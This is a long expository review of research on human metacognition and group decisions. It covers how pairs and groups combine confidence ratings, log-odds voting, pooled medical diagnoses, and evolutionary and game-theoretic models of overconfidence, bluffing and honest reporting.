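### Responsibility for a group

People also become less confident when others depend on their decision. Bao, Edelson and Hare (2026), in *Deciding for others alters metacognition leading to responsibility aversion*, asked people which of two circles contained more dots. On some trials the answer affected only their own pay, and on others the whole group's. They were equally accurate in both cases, but slower and less confident when deciding for the group.

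Participants might have wrongly believed that they performed worse when deciding for the group. To check, Bao and colleagues gave another 108 people feedback after each trial and a summary for each condition every ten trials. Only two people differed significantly in accuracy between conditions, yet people were still less confident when deciding for the group. Bao and colleagues fitted a model of metacognition and found that the drop came mainly from a general bias towards low confidence, not from people judging their own accuracy more noisily.

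People were already underconfident when deciding for themselves, so the further drop in confidence when others had a stake in the result made their calibration worse. This may do little harm if both members of a pair feel equally responsible, because they can still compare their confidence. It would matter more if responsibility made a ship's captain sound less sure than a passenger. But the participants were rating their own decisions, not trying to persuade a partner, so we don't know how much of the drop a listener would notice.

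### Confident players in an online game

*When Confidence and Competence Collide* (Fu, Lee and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2017) studied longer discussions in a geography game, with about 5,800 players and nearly 12,600 team games. Each player explored street-level photographs of an unknown place for up to three minutes, marked a guess on a map, and said whether they knew the region, the country, only the continent, or none of these. The team then discussed the place in a chat room and agreed on a single guess.

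The four levels of confidence correspond to four levels of correctness, so Fu and colleagues could compare the two directly. Someone who says she knows the country but has picked the wrong one is overconfident. More than half of the players misjudged how close they were. More confident players had more influence on the team's guess, even when their own guesses were no more correct, and introduced more ideas into the discussion. Teams whose most correct member was less confident than their least correct member generally did worse than teams with the same mix of correct and incorrect guesses but accurate confidence.

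Fu and colleagues conclude that confidence had more influence than it deserved, but correct answers can come from luck as well as knowledge. A player who recognises a French road sign gets the same score as one who picks France at random, and the team is right to listen more to the player who recognised the sign. Fu and colleagues note that a lucky guesser can look underconfident. Luck may also partly explain why teams did poorly when their most correct member was unsure, since a lucky guesser has no good reasons to offer the others. Following the same players over many games would help separate luck from skill.

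### Faults or workable shortcuts

If explicit metacognition evolved to share confidence accurately, we would not expect people to let a partner's habits change what their own ratings mean, or to give a weak partner as much weight as a strong one. If they do these things because they are bad at sharing confidence, they should continue even when they have the information and incentive to stop. The equality bias fits this prediction, since it persisted despite feedback and payment. So do Bahrami and colleagues' pairs who failed to defer to the better observer despite feedback.

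Bang argues that matching may be sensible when people do not know who is better, because they only need to keep track of each other's ratings and tend to have friends and colleagues of similar ability. The example gives him some support, since Clara and David cannot simply follow Clara if they do not know which of them is better. Choosing one of them at random would make them right 72.5% of the time, and matching is still five points better. Unequal partners may also be less common outside the laboratory. In the first experiment of 2010, even the weaker members were well above the 0.41 threshold for a gain from sharing confidence.

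On this view, people should match most when they cannot tell who is better, and rely on differences in skill once they have good evidence of them. Bang's participants partly did so with their computer partners, but Mahmoodi and colleagues' results are harder to explain. Habits formed among equals may take more than an hour or two to unlearn. But the same explanation could be given for almost any mistake in a short experiment, so it needs support from people who have worked together for years. Members of a hunting party, for example, should know who is the best tracker and give that person's doubts more weight than a novice's certainty.

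Neither view implies that people are bad at judging themselves. Matching their confidence to a partner's didn't reduce people's metacognitive sensitivity, and in Friedemann and colleagues' joint decisions, people seemed to use one estimate to guide their own behaviour while reporting another. If confidence evolved for managing oneself, we would expect the private estimate to be good and the scale for reporting it to be makeshift. Heyes and colleagues would also expect the reporting scale to be adjustable, because they think people must learn from one another how to express confidence.

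A better test would recruit pairs with large, stable differences in skill and tell only half of the pairs, before they start, which partner is better and by how much. If matching and equal weighting are shortcuts people use when they don't know their relative skill, the informed pairs should largely abandon them. If people cannot combine confidence with skill, the information should make little difference. Some of the pairs should also work anonymously, so that people are less likely to hide what they know about each other out of politeness.

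## Combining confidence ratings from people who never meet

People who never meet can't copy each other's confidence, defer out of politeness or persuade each other. An experimenter can still collect their answers and ratings and combine them by computer. If this works about as well as a conversation, the ratings must already contain most of what helps a pair decide well.

### Taking the surer answer

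In *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, Koriat (2012) gave students the contrast task that Bahrami and colleagues had used, but each student worked alone. All saw the same 256 trials in the same order and rated their confidence from 50% to 100%. Koriat then matched students with similar scores to make 19 virtual pairs. On each trial, a computer selected the more confident member's answer, using a rule called maximum confidence slating.

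The rule of taking the surer member's answer was right on 69.88% of trials, compared with 67.82% for the better members. It beat the better member in 18 of the 19 pairs. The gain is small partly because the rule makes no difference when both members give the same answer. They disagreed on about 39% of trials, and Koriat's figures imply that the surer member was right on about 56% of those trials. Adding a third person and taking the surest answer of the three raised accuracy to 71.88%.

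Before comparing the ratings, Koriat rescaled them so that every student had the same average and spread. Otherwise a habitually confident student would have won most of the disagreements. Partners who interact make roughly the same adjustment when they match each other's confidence. The rule also worked with the raw ratings.

A second study, about which of two European countries had the larger area or population, gave similar results. In two further studies, Koriat included many questions that most people get wrong. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

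| Task | Better member | Weaker member | Surer answer | Less sure answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint target | 67.82 | 66.98 | 69.88 | 64.93 |
| Area of countries | 78.44 | 77.93 | 81.44 | 74.93 |
| Population of countries | 79.67 | 79.41 | 81.96 | 77.11 |
| Lines and shapes, most people right | 82.48 | 82.64 | 85.87 | 79.25 |
| Lines and shapes, most people wrong | 26.60 | 25.16 | 19.87 | 31.89 |
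| General knowledge, most people right | 80.57 | 79.71 | 85.57 | 74.71 |
| General knowledge, most people wrong | 23.08 | 22.69 | 19.23 | 26.53 |

When most people misjudged which line was longer or which shape was larger, the more confident member of a pair was right only 19.87% of the time. This was significantly less accurate than either member's own answers, and the pair would have done best by following whoever was less confident. The general-knowledge questions showed the same pattern, but the drop in accuracy relative to the better member was not significant.

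### Confidence and what most people would answer

Koriat explains this reversal with his self-consistency model. In the model, a person choosing between two answers recalls a small sample of clues, picks the answer that most of them favour, and is more confident when more of the clues agree. People with similar experience draw on the same pool of clues. If they are asked whether Oslo or Copenhagen is the capital of Norway, most of the clues point to Oslo. But if they are asked whether Sydney or Canberra is the capital of Australia, the clues mislead them, because they have heard far more about Sydney.

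Suppose 70% of the clues in a pool favour one answer, and each person recalls three at random. A person feels sure when all three clues agree, which happens 37% of the time, and unsure when they split two to one. If most of the clues in the pool favour the right answer, each person is right 78% of the time overall, 93% when sure and 70% when unsure. A pair that follows its surer member, and tosses a coin if both are equally sure, is right 84% of the time.

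If 70% of the clues favour the wrong answer, these figures reverse. Each person is right 22% of the time, but only 7% of the time when sure, and the pair is right 16% of the time. A person can't tell from her own sample that the pool is misleading, so she can't correct the error by examining her confidence more carefully.

This also makes metacognition harder to measure. In the study of lines and shapes, the average correlation between people's confidence and their accuracy was 0.35 on questions that most people got right and −0.27 on questions that most got wrong. A researcher who used only the second kind would conclude that people are generally more confident when they are wrong, although they were judging themselves in the same way on both kinds.

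Misleading questions seem to be uncommon when nobody selects for them. In the study of countries' areas, people who answered correctly were more confident than people who answered incorrectly on 78 questions, and less confident on only nine. Following the more confident person is therefore a good policy on average, but it fails on misleading questions, where a group most needs correcting.

### Arguing over the same questions

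Conversation might help a pair correct a shared mistake, because one member can challenge the other's reasons. Koriat (2015) tested this in *When Two Heads Are Better Than One*. Forty pairs of students judged the lengths of irregular lines, and another 40 pairs answered true-or-false geography questions. Each person answered alone before discussing the question with a partner for as long as they liked.

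In the geography experiment, discussion raised accuracy from 79.46% to 88.75% on questions that most people got right, and lowered it from 34.11% to 21.07% on questions that most got wrong. People became more confident on both kinds. When they later answered alone again, their accuracy on the second kind was 25.71%, so they had recovered only part of the lost accuracy. In the experiment with lines, discussion also improved accuracy on the first kind of question and reduced it on the second.

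Koriat also applied maximum confidence slating to the answers that the members of these pairs had first given alone. The real pairs did better than the rule on questions that most people got right, and worse on the misleading ones. The more confident member's answer prevailed in only 58% of disagreements about lines and 65% of those about geography, so confidence explained only part of the pairs' decisions. Koriat suggests that partners also exchanged arguments. If both drew on a pool of mostly misleading clues, each probably gave the other new reasons to believe the wrong answer.

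Discussion works differently when somebody can demonstrate that an answer is right. Koriat cites work by Trouche and colleagues on reasoning problems, in which people tended to adopt the right solution once a group member had it, even if that member was less confident than others who were wrong. People judging which of two squiggly lines is longer can't prove their answer by argument. Giving the same pairs both kinds of problem would show more directly when dialogue adds something that confidence ratings can't.

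### Virtual and real partners of unequal skill

Koriat matched the members of his 2012 pairs for accuracy, which favours a rule that treats everyone's confidence as equally trustworthy. In *Does interaction matter?*, Bang and colleagues applied the rule to 29 real pairs without matching them. The two men in each pair rated their confidence privately, then saw each other's answers and ratings. If they disagreed, one of them, chosen at random, decided for the pair. In 15 of the pairs, the men could also talk before the decision.

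The rule beat the better member only if the weaker one was more than about 0.6 times as sensitive to the target. Weighted confidence sharing predicts a gain from about 0.41, but it assumes that people report their signal-to-noise ratio exactly, whereas these men used a scale with five steps on each side. Real pairs did better than the rule when the weaker member was less than about 0.8 times as sensitive as the better one. Pairs who could talk did not differ significantly from those who saw only ratings, but with so few pairs, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

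Real pairs more often followed the member with the larger area under the type 2 ROC curve, which is one sign that they judged whose confidence to trust. The ratio of the two members' areas explained about 30% of the variation in whom they followed. But this area also grows with accuracy, and the men got feedback on every trial, so they may instead have noticed who was right more often. Either way, they did not treat each other as complete equals, so the equality bias that Mahmoodi and colleagues found looks like a tendency to adjust too little for differences in skill.

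Rescaling everyone's ratings to the same average and spread made the rule work better for partners of similar skill and slightly worse for partners of unequal skill. Confidence matching caused the same problem for Clara and David, the two referees. If Clara sounds surer than David because she is usually right, removing that difference discards useful information.

### Weighting votes by log odds

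Maximum confidence slating uses only the most confident person's answer. This can waste information in a group of three or more, because several people who are fairly sure may together have better evidence than one who is very sure.

Suppose answers A and B are equally likely to be right at the outset. If a calibrated person chooses A with confidence *c*, then by Bayes' rule her evidence is *c*/(1 − *c*) times as likely if A is right as if B is right. If people's evidence is independent given the right answer, the ratio for their combined evidence is the product of their individual ratios.

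One person votes for A at 0.9, and two vote for B at 0.6. The vote for A has odds of 0.9/0.1 = 9, and each vote for B has odds of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. The combined odds in favour of A are

9 / (1.5 × 1.5) = 9 / 2.25 = 4,

so the group should choose A with a confidence of 4/5, or 0.8. A majority vote would have chosen B.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. Each vote then has a weight of

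w = ln(*c* / (1 − *c*)),

and the group chooses the answer with the larger total. A vote at 0.5 has no weight, one at 0.6 has a weight of 0.41, and one at 0.9 has a weight of 2.20. It would take six people at 0.6 to outvote one at 0.9. With only two people, the rule always picks the same answer as maximum confidence slating, but it also gives the confidence that the pair should have in that answer.

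Partners in the weighted confidence sharing model add their signal-to-noise ratios, which is different from adding log odds. The signal-detection example in *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognition* shows that if the stimuli always have the same strength, an ideal observer's log odds are *d′* × *z*, where *d′* is her sensitivity and *z* is her signal divided by its noise.

If a woman with a *d′* of 2 has a signal favouring A with *z* = 1, and a man with a *d′* of 1 has a signal favouring B with *z* = 1.5, they will choose B if they add their *z* values. But her log odds for A are 2 and his for B are 1.5, so she is 88% sure, he is 82% sure, and they should choose A.

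Log odds don't solve the problem of Anna and Ben, whose task mixed easy and hard trials. The multiplication requires their evidence to be independent once the right answer is fixed, but it wasn't, because the strength of the target affected what both of them saw.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose two people each report 0.8 for the same answer. Each report gives odds of 4 to 1, so the rule gives combined odds of 16 to 1, or a confidence of 16/17 (about 0.94). That is correct if their evidence is independent. But if both relied on exactly the same evidence, the second report adds nothing, and the combined confidence should stay at 0.8.

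*Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* (Meyen, Sigg and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of several radiologists looking at one X-ray. If the image is poor, it may mislead all of them in the same way. If ten radiologists agreed, each with confidence 0.8, the rule would still produce odds of about a million to one from that single image.

To tell whether the right figure is 0.8 or 0.94, whoever combines the ratings has to know where the opinions came from. A conversation could help, because two doctors can quickly discover that they are relying on the same image. But Koriat's students became surer of their shared errors when they talked, so people may not discount overlapping evidence even when they could discover it.

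Shared errors also reduce the gain from taking the more confident answer. Koriat asked 50 students to judge the lines and shapes twice, a week apart, and had the computer select the more confident of each student's two answers. On questions that most people got right, this gave 82.54% correct, compared with an average of 81.24% for the two sessions. A student's more confident answer was 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the less confident one, compared with 6.6 points when the two answers came from different people. Koriat attributes the difference to the greater independence of answers from different people, which had a correlation of 0.02, compared with 0.63 for two answers from the same person.

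### Weighted votes, majorities and real discussions

Meyen and colleagues compared weighted voting with real discussions in seven groups of three students. A computer generated red and blue discs using either a fair coin or a coin that gave 60% red. Each student saw a different rapid sequence of 11 to 13 discs from the same coin, so their evidence was independent. Each then privately judged which coin had been used and rated their confidence. Afterwards the three discussed their evidence and agreed on an answer and a joint confidence rating.

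The real groups chose the better-supported coin on 76.2% of trials, and weighting the students' private votes by their log odds gave the same result. A simple majority vote chose it on 66.7%. The weighted vote was significantly better than the majority vote (p = 0.030), but the evidence that real groups beat the majority vote depended on the test used (p = 0.084 or 0.016). Meyen and colleagues had designed half of the trials so that one confident person should outweigh two unsure ones. On a more ordinary set of trials, majority voting would have come closer to the other two methods.

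The groups were less confident in the result than the private ratings justified, and they seemed to give the three votes more equal weight than the rule does. In the earlier example, a group with the average tendencies that Meyen and colleagues estimated would still choose A, but with a confidence of 58% instead of 80%. In such a group, four people at 0.6 could outvote the one at 0.9, whereas the rule requires six. The evidence for more equal weights was inconclusive, because a simpler model with the ideal weights and only the lower confidence fitted about as well once the comparison allowed for its simplicity. The lower confidence might be a sensible habit if people's evidence usually overlaps in everyday life.

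In a group of three, as in a pair, the gain from combining answers depends on the members' metacognitive sensitivity. *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognition* gives the example of three people who are each right 70% of the time and have independent evidence. If their confidence never varies, the best possible combination of their answers is right 78% of the time. If their confidence varies as it would under the normally distributed noise of signal detection theory, this rises to 82%. If each of them knows 40% of the answers for certain and knows that the rest are guesses, it rises to 89%.

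### Pooling doctors' diagnoses

Doctors' confidence has been less useful than these calculations might suggest. For *Collective Intelligence Increases Diagnostic Accuracy in a General Practice Setting* (2024), Blanchard, Herzog and colleagues formed virtual groups of three to nine from British general practitioners who had diagnosed fictitious patients. One data set covered 260 doctors who had read case descriptions, and the other covered 30 who had examined actors.

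Taking the most common diagnosis in a group consistently beat the average doctor, and the advantage grew with group size. Taking the most confident doctor's diagnosis helped only slightly with the written cases and not at all with the actors. Choosing the most experienced doctor generally made things worse.

Confidence was only weakly related to accuracy in the written cases and unrelated to it with the actors. Blanchard and colleagues suspect that doctors used the rating scales differently, and that some may have been overconfident. Choosing the doctors' most common diagnosis has another advantage when there are many possible diseases, because doctors who are wrong often choose different ones. But it lowered accuracy for some patients, mainly those whom most doctors misdiagnosed.

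The comparison did not test log-odds weighting. The doctors rated their confidence on scales of 1 to 8 or 1 to 10, not as probabilities, and the confidence rule used only the most confident doctor's diagnosis or a vote among the three most confident. A weighted vote might have used any information in the ratings without discarding the other doctors' diagnoses.

Other medical studies suggest that following the most confident person is a poor way to use confidence. In *Utilizing a Digital Swarm Intelligence Platform to Improve Consensus Among Radiologists*, the majority vote of three trainee radiologists agreed better with the reference diagnosis than the most confident trainee did. Kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.27 for the majority vote and 0.15 for the most confident trainee. With five trainees, the gap was wider, at 0.31 and 0.14.

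*Analysis of Collective Human Intelligence for Diagnosis of Pigmented Skin Lesions* reports that non-experts were right more often when their confidence was high (61.4% of the images) than when it was low (51.9%). But discarding the unsure answers did not improve accuracy when eight non-experts were pooled. The pool was right on 68.5% of the images with all answers included and 68.4% with only the confident ones, both about the same as a single expert.

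Koriat compared his three-person rule with his two-person rule but not with a majority vote, so his results don't show how much the surest person's answer is worth in a group large enough for a majority vote.

### When most people are wrong

Weighting answers by confidence can't correct a group's mistake if the people who are wrong are also more confident. Prelec and colleagues proposed the "surprisingly popular" method instead. Each person gives an answer and also predicts what percentage of people will give the same one. The group then adopts the answer that is more common than people predicted.

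*Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* uses the example of Los Angeles and Reno. Most people think Los Angeles is further west, but it is Reno. Suppose 70% choose Los Angeles and expect 90% of people to agree. The other 30% choose Reno, but they know the common mistake and expect 80% of people to make it. The average prediction for Los Angeles is

0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 80% = 87%.

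Only 70% chose it, so Los Angeles is less popular than predicted. Reno received 30% against a predicted 13%, and the method selects it.

This works because some people know both the right answer and the mistake that others will make. It would not help if the minority were right by luck, as in the self-consistency model. Suppose 78% of people say that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and they expect 70% to say the same. The other 22% say Canberra because they happened to recall an unusual set of clues, and they expect 65% to say Canberra. The average prediction for Sydney is then about 62%. Sydney's actual share of 78% is higher than predicted, so the method selects the wrong city.

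The method also relies on a different ability than confidence weighting does. Predicting how many people will make a mistake takes mentalising, and a person could do this well without being able to judge how likely her own answer is to be right.

### Ratings made without a partner in mind

Koriat's virtual pairs gained from confidence ratings although their members never communicated, so a group can benefit from such ratings without dialogue. The ratings were still explicit reports, however, and a computer compared them. These results fit well with Shea and colleagues' claim that reportable confidence helps people pool their judgements.

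Bang and colleagues' data suggest that deliberate confidence ratings are more useful for joint decisions than response speed, an involuntary sign of confidence. People tend to answer faster when they are more confident, so the researchers also tried a rule that took the faster member's answer. This rule outperformed the better member in only five of the 29 pairs and did much worse than the rule based on ratings. However, a programming error had distorted some response times, and the researchers could not adjust for people who always answer quickly.

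This design gives little support to the idea that confidence evolved for dialogue. Koriat's students had nobody to persuade or inform, yet their ratings were accurate enough to help strangers, as we would also expect if confidence had evolved for private use. The ratings even helped a little in choosing between a student's own two answers, as they might for someone deciding alone. But early humans had no computer to pool their ratings, so they would have needed to talk or gesture to benefit from one another's confidence.

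In Koriat's model, confidence is linked to consensus because people draw their clues from the same pool, whether or not they ever need to agree. The link therefore need not be a sign of a social function, although it could be useful to a group. Hunters who have to agree on a valley need to know which one the others will choose, and a feeling that follows the common answer would help them even when that answer is wrong.

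## Evolutionary models of honest and inflated confidence

The students in Koriat's virtual pairs had nothing to gain by sounding surer than they were, but a hunter who wants the party to go to his favourite valley has a reason to exaggerate. If his companions believe him, he gets his way, though the party may catch less. Exaggeration can spread if getting his way is worth more to him than his share of the lost meat. His companions would then do better to ignore how sure he sounds, and nobody would gain by reporting confidence accurately. So although accurate reports help the group, they can last only if they benefit both the people who make them and the people who act on them.

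A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once everyone uses it, a rare individual who uses a different one does worse. The best-known model that applies this idea to confidence suggests that accurate confidence is often unstable, though the people in the model compete and never speak.

### A contest over a resource

In *The Evolution of Overconfidence* (2009), Johnson and Fowler modeled whether people who overrate themselves could outcompete people who don't. *Nature* published the model in 2011.

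Two people find a carcass worth *r*. If only one claims it, she gets it without a fight. If both claim it, they fight, each loses an amount *c*, and the stronger takes the carcass. If neither claims it, neither gets anything. The difference in strength between them, *a*, varies across encounters, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

Each person overestimates her rival's strength by ε half of the time and underestimates it by ε the other half. She also adds a constant *k* to her estimate of her own strength, which is positive if she is overconfident, zero if unbiased and negative if underconfident. She claims the carcass whenever she believes she is stronger. Without errors or bias, nobody would fight, because the weaker person would always give way.

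Suppose ε is 0.5 and everyone has a bias of *k* = 0.5. When someone overestimates her rival, her bias cancels the error and she claims the carcass only if she really is stronger. When she underestimates him, the bias adds to the error, and she claims it unless he is stronger by more than 1. The stronger person therefore always claims the carcass, and the weaker one claims it half the time when the gap is less than 1. They fight in 34% of encounters (Φ(1) − ½), and each gets half the carcasses.

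The table, calculated from Johnson and Fowler's equations, compares this person with a rare unbiased or underconfident person who meets the same overconfident rivals. Each person's payoff is *r* times the share of carcasses she gets, minus *c* times the share of encounters in which she fights.

| Bias in self-assessment | Gets the carcass | Fights | Payoff if *r* = 2*c* | Payoff if *r* = *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
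| +0.5 | 50% | 34% | 0.66*c* | 0.16*c* |
| 0 | 40% | 22% | 0.59*c* | 0.19*c* |
| −0.5 | 33% | 9% | 0.57*c* | 0.24*c* |

Overconfidence does best when the value of the carcass is twice the harm from a fight, and worst when the two are equal. Among these rivals, it helps a person because it stops her from walking away from fights she would have won, though claiming the carcass against stronger people only harms her.

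Johnson and Fowler prove that when *r*/*c* is above 3/2, the only stable population is one in which everyone is overconfident by exactly ε. Between 1/3 and 3/2, a mixture of overconfident and underconfident people is stable, and so is an unbiased population if errors are small enough. Below 1/3, underconfident people take over, in some cases alongside unbiased people. If errors are normally distributed, overconfidence evolves above a ratio of about 0.7 and underconfidence below it, so unbiased people persist only if the ratio is exactly at the boundary. In both versions, the best bias grows with the size of the errors, so people should be most biased about the rivals they know least.

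In the same example, selection can make everyone worse off. With *r* = 2*c*, people would earn 0.81*c* each in an unbiased population and 0.66*c* each in the overconfident one. But a single overconfident person in the unbiased population would earn 0.88*c*, partly because stronger rivals would sometimes give way to her.

### Biased beliefs and biased actions

Someone with a bias of 0.5 who claims the carcass when she thinks she is stronger makes the same choices as an unbiased person who claims it unless she thinks she is weaker by more than 0.5, so the two are indistinguishable in the model. Selection favours false belief in the model only because people have to fight whenever they think they are stronger and never otherwise, so *k* is the only thing that selection can change.

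Marshall, Trimmer and colleagues (2013), in *On evolutionary explanations of cognitive biases*, think explanations based on overestimating one's chances in a conflict are seriously incomplete. They want biologists to separate cognitive biases from biases in outcomes, and suggest studying how the mechanisms behind behaviour limit what can evolve. Johnson and Fowler concede part of this by showing that their overconfident people act as if weighing up a risky choice.

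A pedestrian can look both ways without believing that a car is coming. Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues (2013), in *The evolution of error*, accept that such caution could work as well as a false belief when one mistake is more harmful than another. But they argue that a bias might use fewer resources, work faster, or evolve more easily from existing brain mechanisms. Evolution might also keep a bias if every path to a better solution passed through worse ones. People also seldom know how likely and how harmful each mistake is, which they would need to know to calculate the best choice. Johnson and colleagues cite a model by McKay and Efferson in which false beliefs can be beneficial when something prevents people from updating their beliefs by Bayes' rule.

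A biased belief might have evolved for these reasons, but they do not establish that one did. Fox (2024) suggests instead that people inherit an ability to change how much evidence they demand, using experience and what others have taught them about how harmful errors are. In the table, the bias that does best when *r* is twice *c* does worst when they are equal, so this more flexible ability should do better if stakes vary.

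*Learning, exploitation and bias in games* makes a better case for bias. In its model, people play a game repeatedly and learn which of two actions gives the higher payoff. If they learn from true payoffs, they settle into a pattern in which those who take the more selfish action earn more. Selection then favours people who overvalue that action from the start, because this bias affects who ends up in which role. But the bias concerns how good an action is, so the model provides little evidence about whether people misjudge their own accuracy.

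This dispute affects whether people have accurate confidence to share. If they act boldly on accurate beliefs, they can still give a partner an accurate report when cooperation benefits them. If their beliefs are inflated, even an honest report will be inflated, though a partner who knew their habits could correct for a constant bias.

Johnson and Fowler's overconfidence also differs from the kind that misleads a partner in a visual task. *Overconfidence is universal?* (Muthukrishna, Henrich and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes overestimating one's performance or one's rank among other people from being surer of a belief than the evidence justifies. The carcass model is about strength relative to a rival. A lookout could overestimate her strength and still report accurately how well she saw the rocks.

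### Talk that costs nothing

The people in Johnson and Fowler's model cannot tell each other how strong they feel. If they could, a confident claim might be a bluff. Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender can lie without direct penalty and the receiver cannot verify it. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Cheap Talk*, if the two people want the same outcome, there is an equilibrium in which the sender reveals everything. If one person's gain is always the other's loss, messages achieve no more than meaningless ones would.

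Most partners are somewhere in between. In the pair from earlier, each member is 90% sure on half of the questions and guesses on the rest. When they disagree, they follow whoever says she is surer, and they toss a coin if both claim the same confidence. Suppose a right answer is worth 10 points to each, and whoever gets her way in a disagreement receives a bonus of *B* points, perhaps in prestige.

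A member who is guessing could say she is sure. If her partner is also guessing, she gets her way every time instead of half the time, and the pair is as accurate as before. If her partner is sure, they toss a coin, so she gets her way half the time instead of never, but the pair's chance of being right drops from 90% to 50%. Each case accounts for half of the disagreements, so on average the lie gains her *B*/2 points in bonuses and loses her 2 through lower accuracy. With an honest partner, she should stay honest as long as the bonus is below 4 points.

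Honest reports can survive some conflict of interest, but they may become less precise. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) analysed a sender who knows something that a receiver needs, but who wants a somewhat different response from the one the receiver would choose. They found that in equilibrium the sender divides the possible values into ranges and in effect reports only which range the true value is in.

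Suppose a lookout's confidence is equally likely to be anywhere from 50% to 100%, and she always wants the helmsman to think she is 5 points surer than she is. If he believed whatever number she gave, she would say 75% when she was 70% sure. If he learned to subtract 5, she would say 80%, and the numbers would soon be useless. But she can still inform him by saying "not so sure" when her confidence is below 65% and "sure" when it is above. He takes these phrases to mean 57.5% and 82.5%, the averages of the two ranges.

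At exactly 65% she would like him to think 70%, which is equally far from both averages, so she has no reason to move the boundary. She does better using the weaker word below 65% and the stronger word above it. With this bias, no set of three words would be stable. If she wanted to sound only 2 points surer, a set of up to four words could be stable. If she wanted to sound 12.5 or more points surer, he should ignore her.

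The stronger word also covers a wider range, 35 points compared with 15, so language becomes vaguer where a listener most needs to know how sure someone is. Everyday words for confidence fit this pattern, but people also use them when they have no reason to deceive. The pairs in *Optimally interacting minds*, for example, shared a goal but almost never used numbers to express their confidence.

### Being found out

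The lookout's report is cheap talk only if she never faces consequences for it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats cheap talk as one end of a continuum whose other end is information that the sender can withhold but not falsify. Expressions of confidence can fall anywhere on this continuum. A hesitant voice is harder to fake than the word "sure", so a partner might reasonably trust it more. This poses a difficulty for the coordination hypothesis, because the deliberate reports that explicit metacognition makes possible are easier to falsify than involuntary signs. But listeners can also remember a clear statement and hold it against the speaker.

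*Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) reports two experiments in which an error in testimony damaged a witness's credibility more if the witness had been confident about it. The British Psychological Society describes one experiment in which participants judged two witnesses to a car accident. Participants initially found the confident witness more credible, but after learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, they found the unconfident one more credible.

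MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney then asked participants to choose between opposing witnesses. Neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained whom participants believed. A witness's credibility depended on whether they had shown good calibration. The researchers conclude that people treat confidence as a sign of accuracy when they know nothing else about the speaker, but stop relying on it once they can see how the speaker's confidence relates to their accuracy.

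These experiments show that listeners can penalise misplaced confidence, which is necessary for honest reporting. But a single error is weak evidence of poor calibration, because a perfectly calibrated witness who says she is 90% sure will still be wrong one time in ten. Participants were also judging whether to believe strangers. In a group, a member who loses credibility may keep her status, because others may still admire her boldness or let her lead.

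In the example of the pair, a penalty can restore honesty even when getting one's way is worth as much as being right. Suppose the bonus is 10 points, and a member who says "sure" in a disagreement and proves wrong loses *D* points. Someone who is only guessing proves wrong in 70% of the disagreements, since her partner is often sure and usually right. Without the penalty, lying would gain her 3 points on average, so a penalty above about 4.3 points deters it. But if the penalty exceeded about 39 points, even someone who was 90% sure would do better to say she was unsure, so partners who punish every confident mistake severely also lose information.

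Repeated dealings make exaggeration easier to detect, but only if it is large. Suppose a man always says he is 90% sure. If he is right half the time, it takes about six outcomes on average for the evidence to reach 20 to 1 against his claim. If he is right 80% of the time, it takes about 67. A hunting party might never see that many comparable decisions by one man, so modest exaggeration could last even in a group that punishes liars.

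*Learning Whom to Trust* (2026) suggests that misplaced confidence can spread even when nobody lies. In its simulations, community members learn which of several options is best and treat one another's confidence as a sign of credibility. Each member's confidence comes from the process by which it chooses, and a few lucky results can make it confident in a poor option. In the first half of learning, confidence averaged 0.98 for right choices and 0.73 for wrong ones, but it exceeded 0.9 for some wrong choices. Other members could adopt these errors before enough evidence had accumulated to correct them.

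Confidence was still higher on average for right choices, so listeners who ignored it would have lost useful information. But listeners need to know whom to trust before they have seen many outcomes. A reputation for calibration helps them later, when they may already share the mistake. Honest reporting alone therefore does not guarantee that a community gains from sharing confidence.

A penalty may also affect bluffing and self-deception differently. In *The coevolution of overconfidence and bluffing in the resource competition game* (2016), players on a network compete for a resource and can vary in how strong they think they are and how strong they appear to others. Bluffing generally evolved to a higher level than overconfidence, but punishment reduced bluffing more easily. If the same holds for people, punishing false confidence in a group will change what its members say more easily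 than what they believe.

Johnson and Fowler repeat the biologist Robert Trivers's idea that people deceive themselves to deceive others better. On that view, conscious confidence exists partly to persuade and should be most inflated when a person wants to win an argument. This view competes directly with the coordination hypothesis. Both explain why confidence is easy to express, but only the coordination hypothesis predicts that it will be accurate.

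### Advisers who want to be chosen

People who can choose their partners can also punish exaggeration by going to somebody else. Hertz, Palminteri and colleagues, including Frith and Bahrami, studied this situation in *Neural computations underpinning the strategic management of influence in advice giving* (2017). A client was looking for a coin in a black or a white urn. On each trial, the client first chose one of two advisers. Both advisers then saw a grid of black and white squares for half a second. The proportion of black squares was the probability that the coin was in the black urn. Each adviser gave advice on a scale from "certainly black" to "certainly white". The client opened the urn that the chosen adviser recommended, and everyone saw what was inside.

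According to a theory by Bayarri and DeGroot, an adviser should exaggerate her confidence when the client ignores her, because she has little influence to lose and a bold prediction that comes true may win the client over. If the client already follows her, she should be more cautious than the evidence warrants, because she could lose her influence by making a confident error. Social rank theory, by contrast, predicts that people who fear exclusion will be timid when ignored and bold when followed.

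In three groups totalling 119 people, each participant played an adviser, while computer programs played the client and the rival. Advisers overstated their confidence overall. They did so more when the client had ignored them than when the client had chosen them, as Bayarri and DeGroot's theory predicts, but the difference was modest (0.28 standard deviations, p = 0.002). They exaggerated most when they had recently given better advice than their rival and the client had still chosen the rival. The same pattern appeared in another 16 groups in which people played all three roles. About a third of the participants in the computer version instead exaggerated more when the client had chosen them.

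The fact that participants generally overstated their confidence is weak evidence that they wanted to influence the client, because after seeing a grid for half a second they may sincerely have thought the evidence was stronger than it was, or used the scale carelessly. The fact that their confidence changed with the client's choice is better evidence, because the grids were no different when the client had chosen someone else. Two of the three groups received fixed pay, so many participants seem to have adjusted their confidence without earning anything by it. Perhaps they found it rewarding to be chosen, or carried over a habit from ordinary life.

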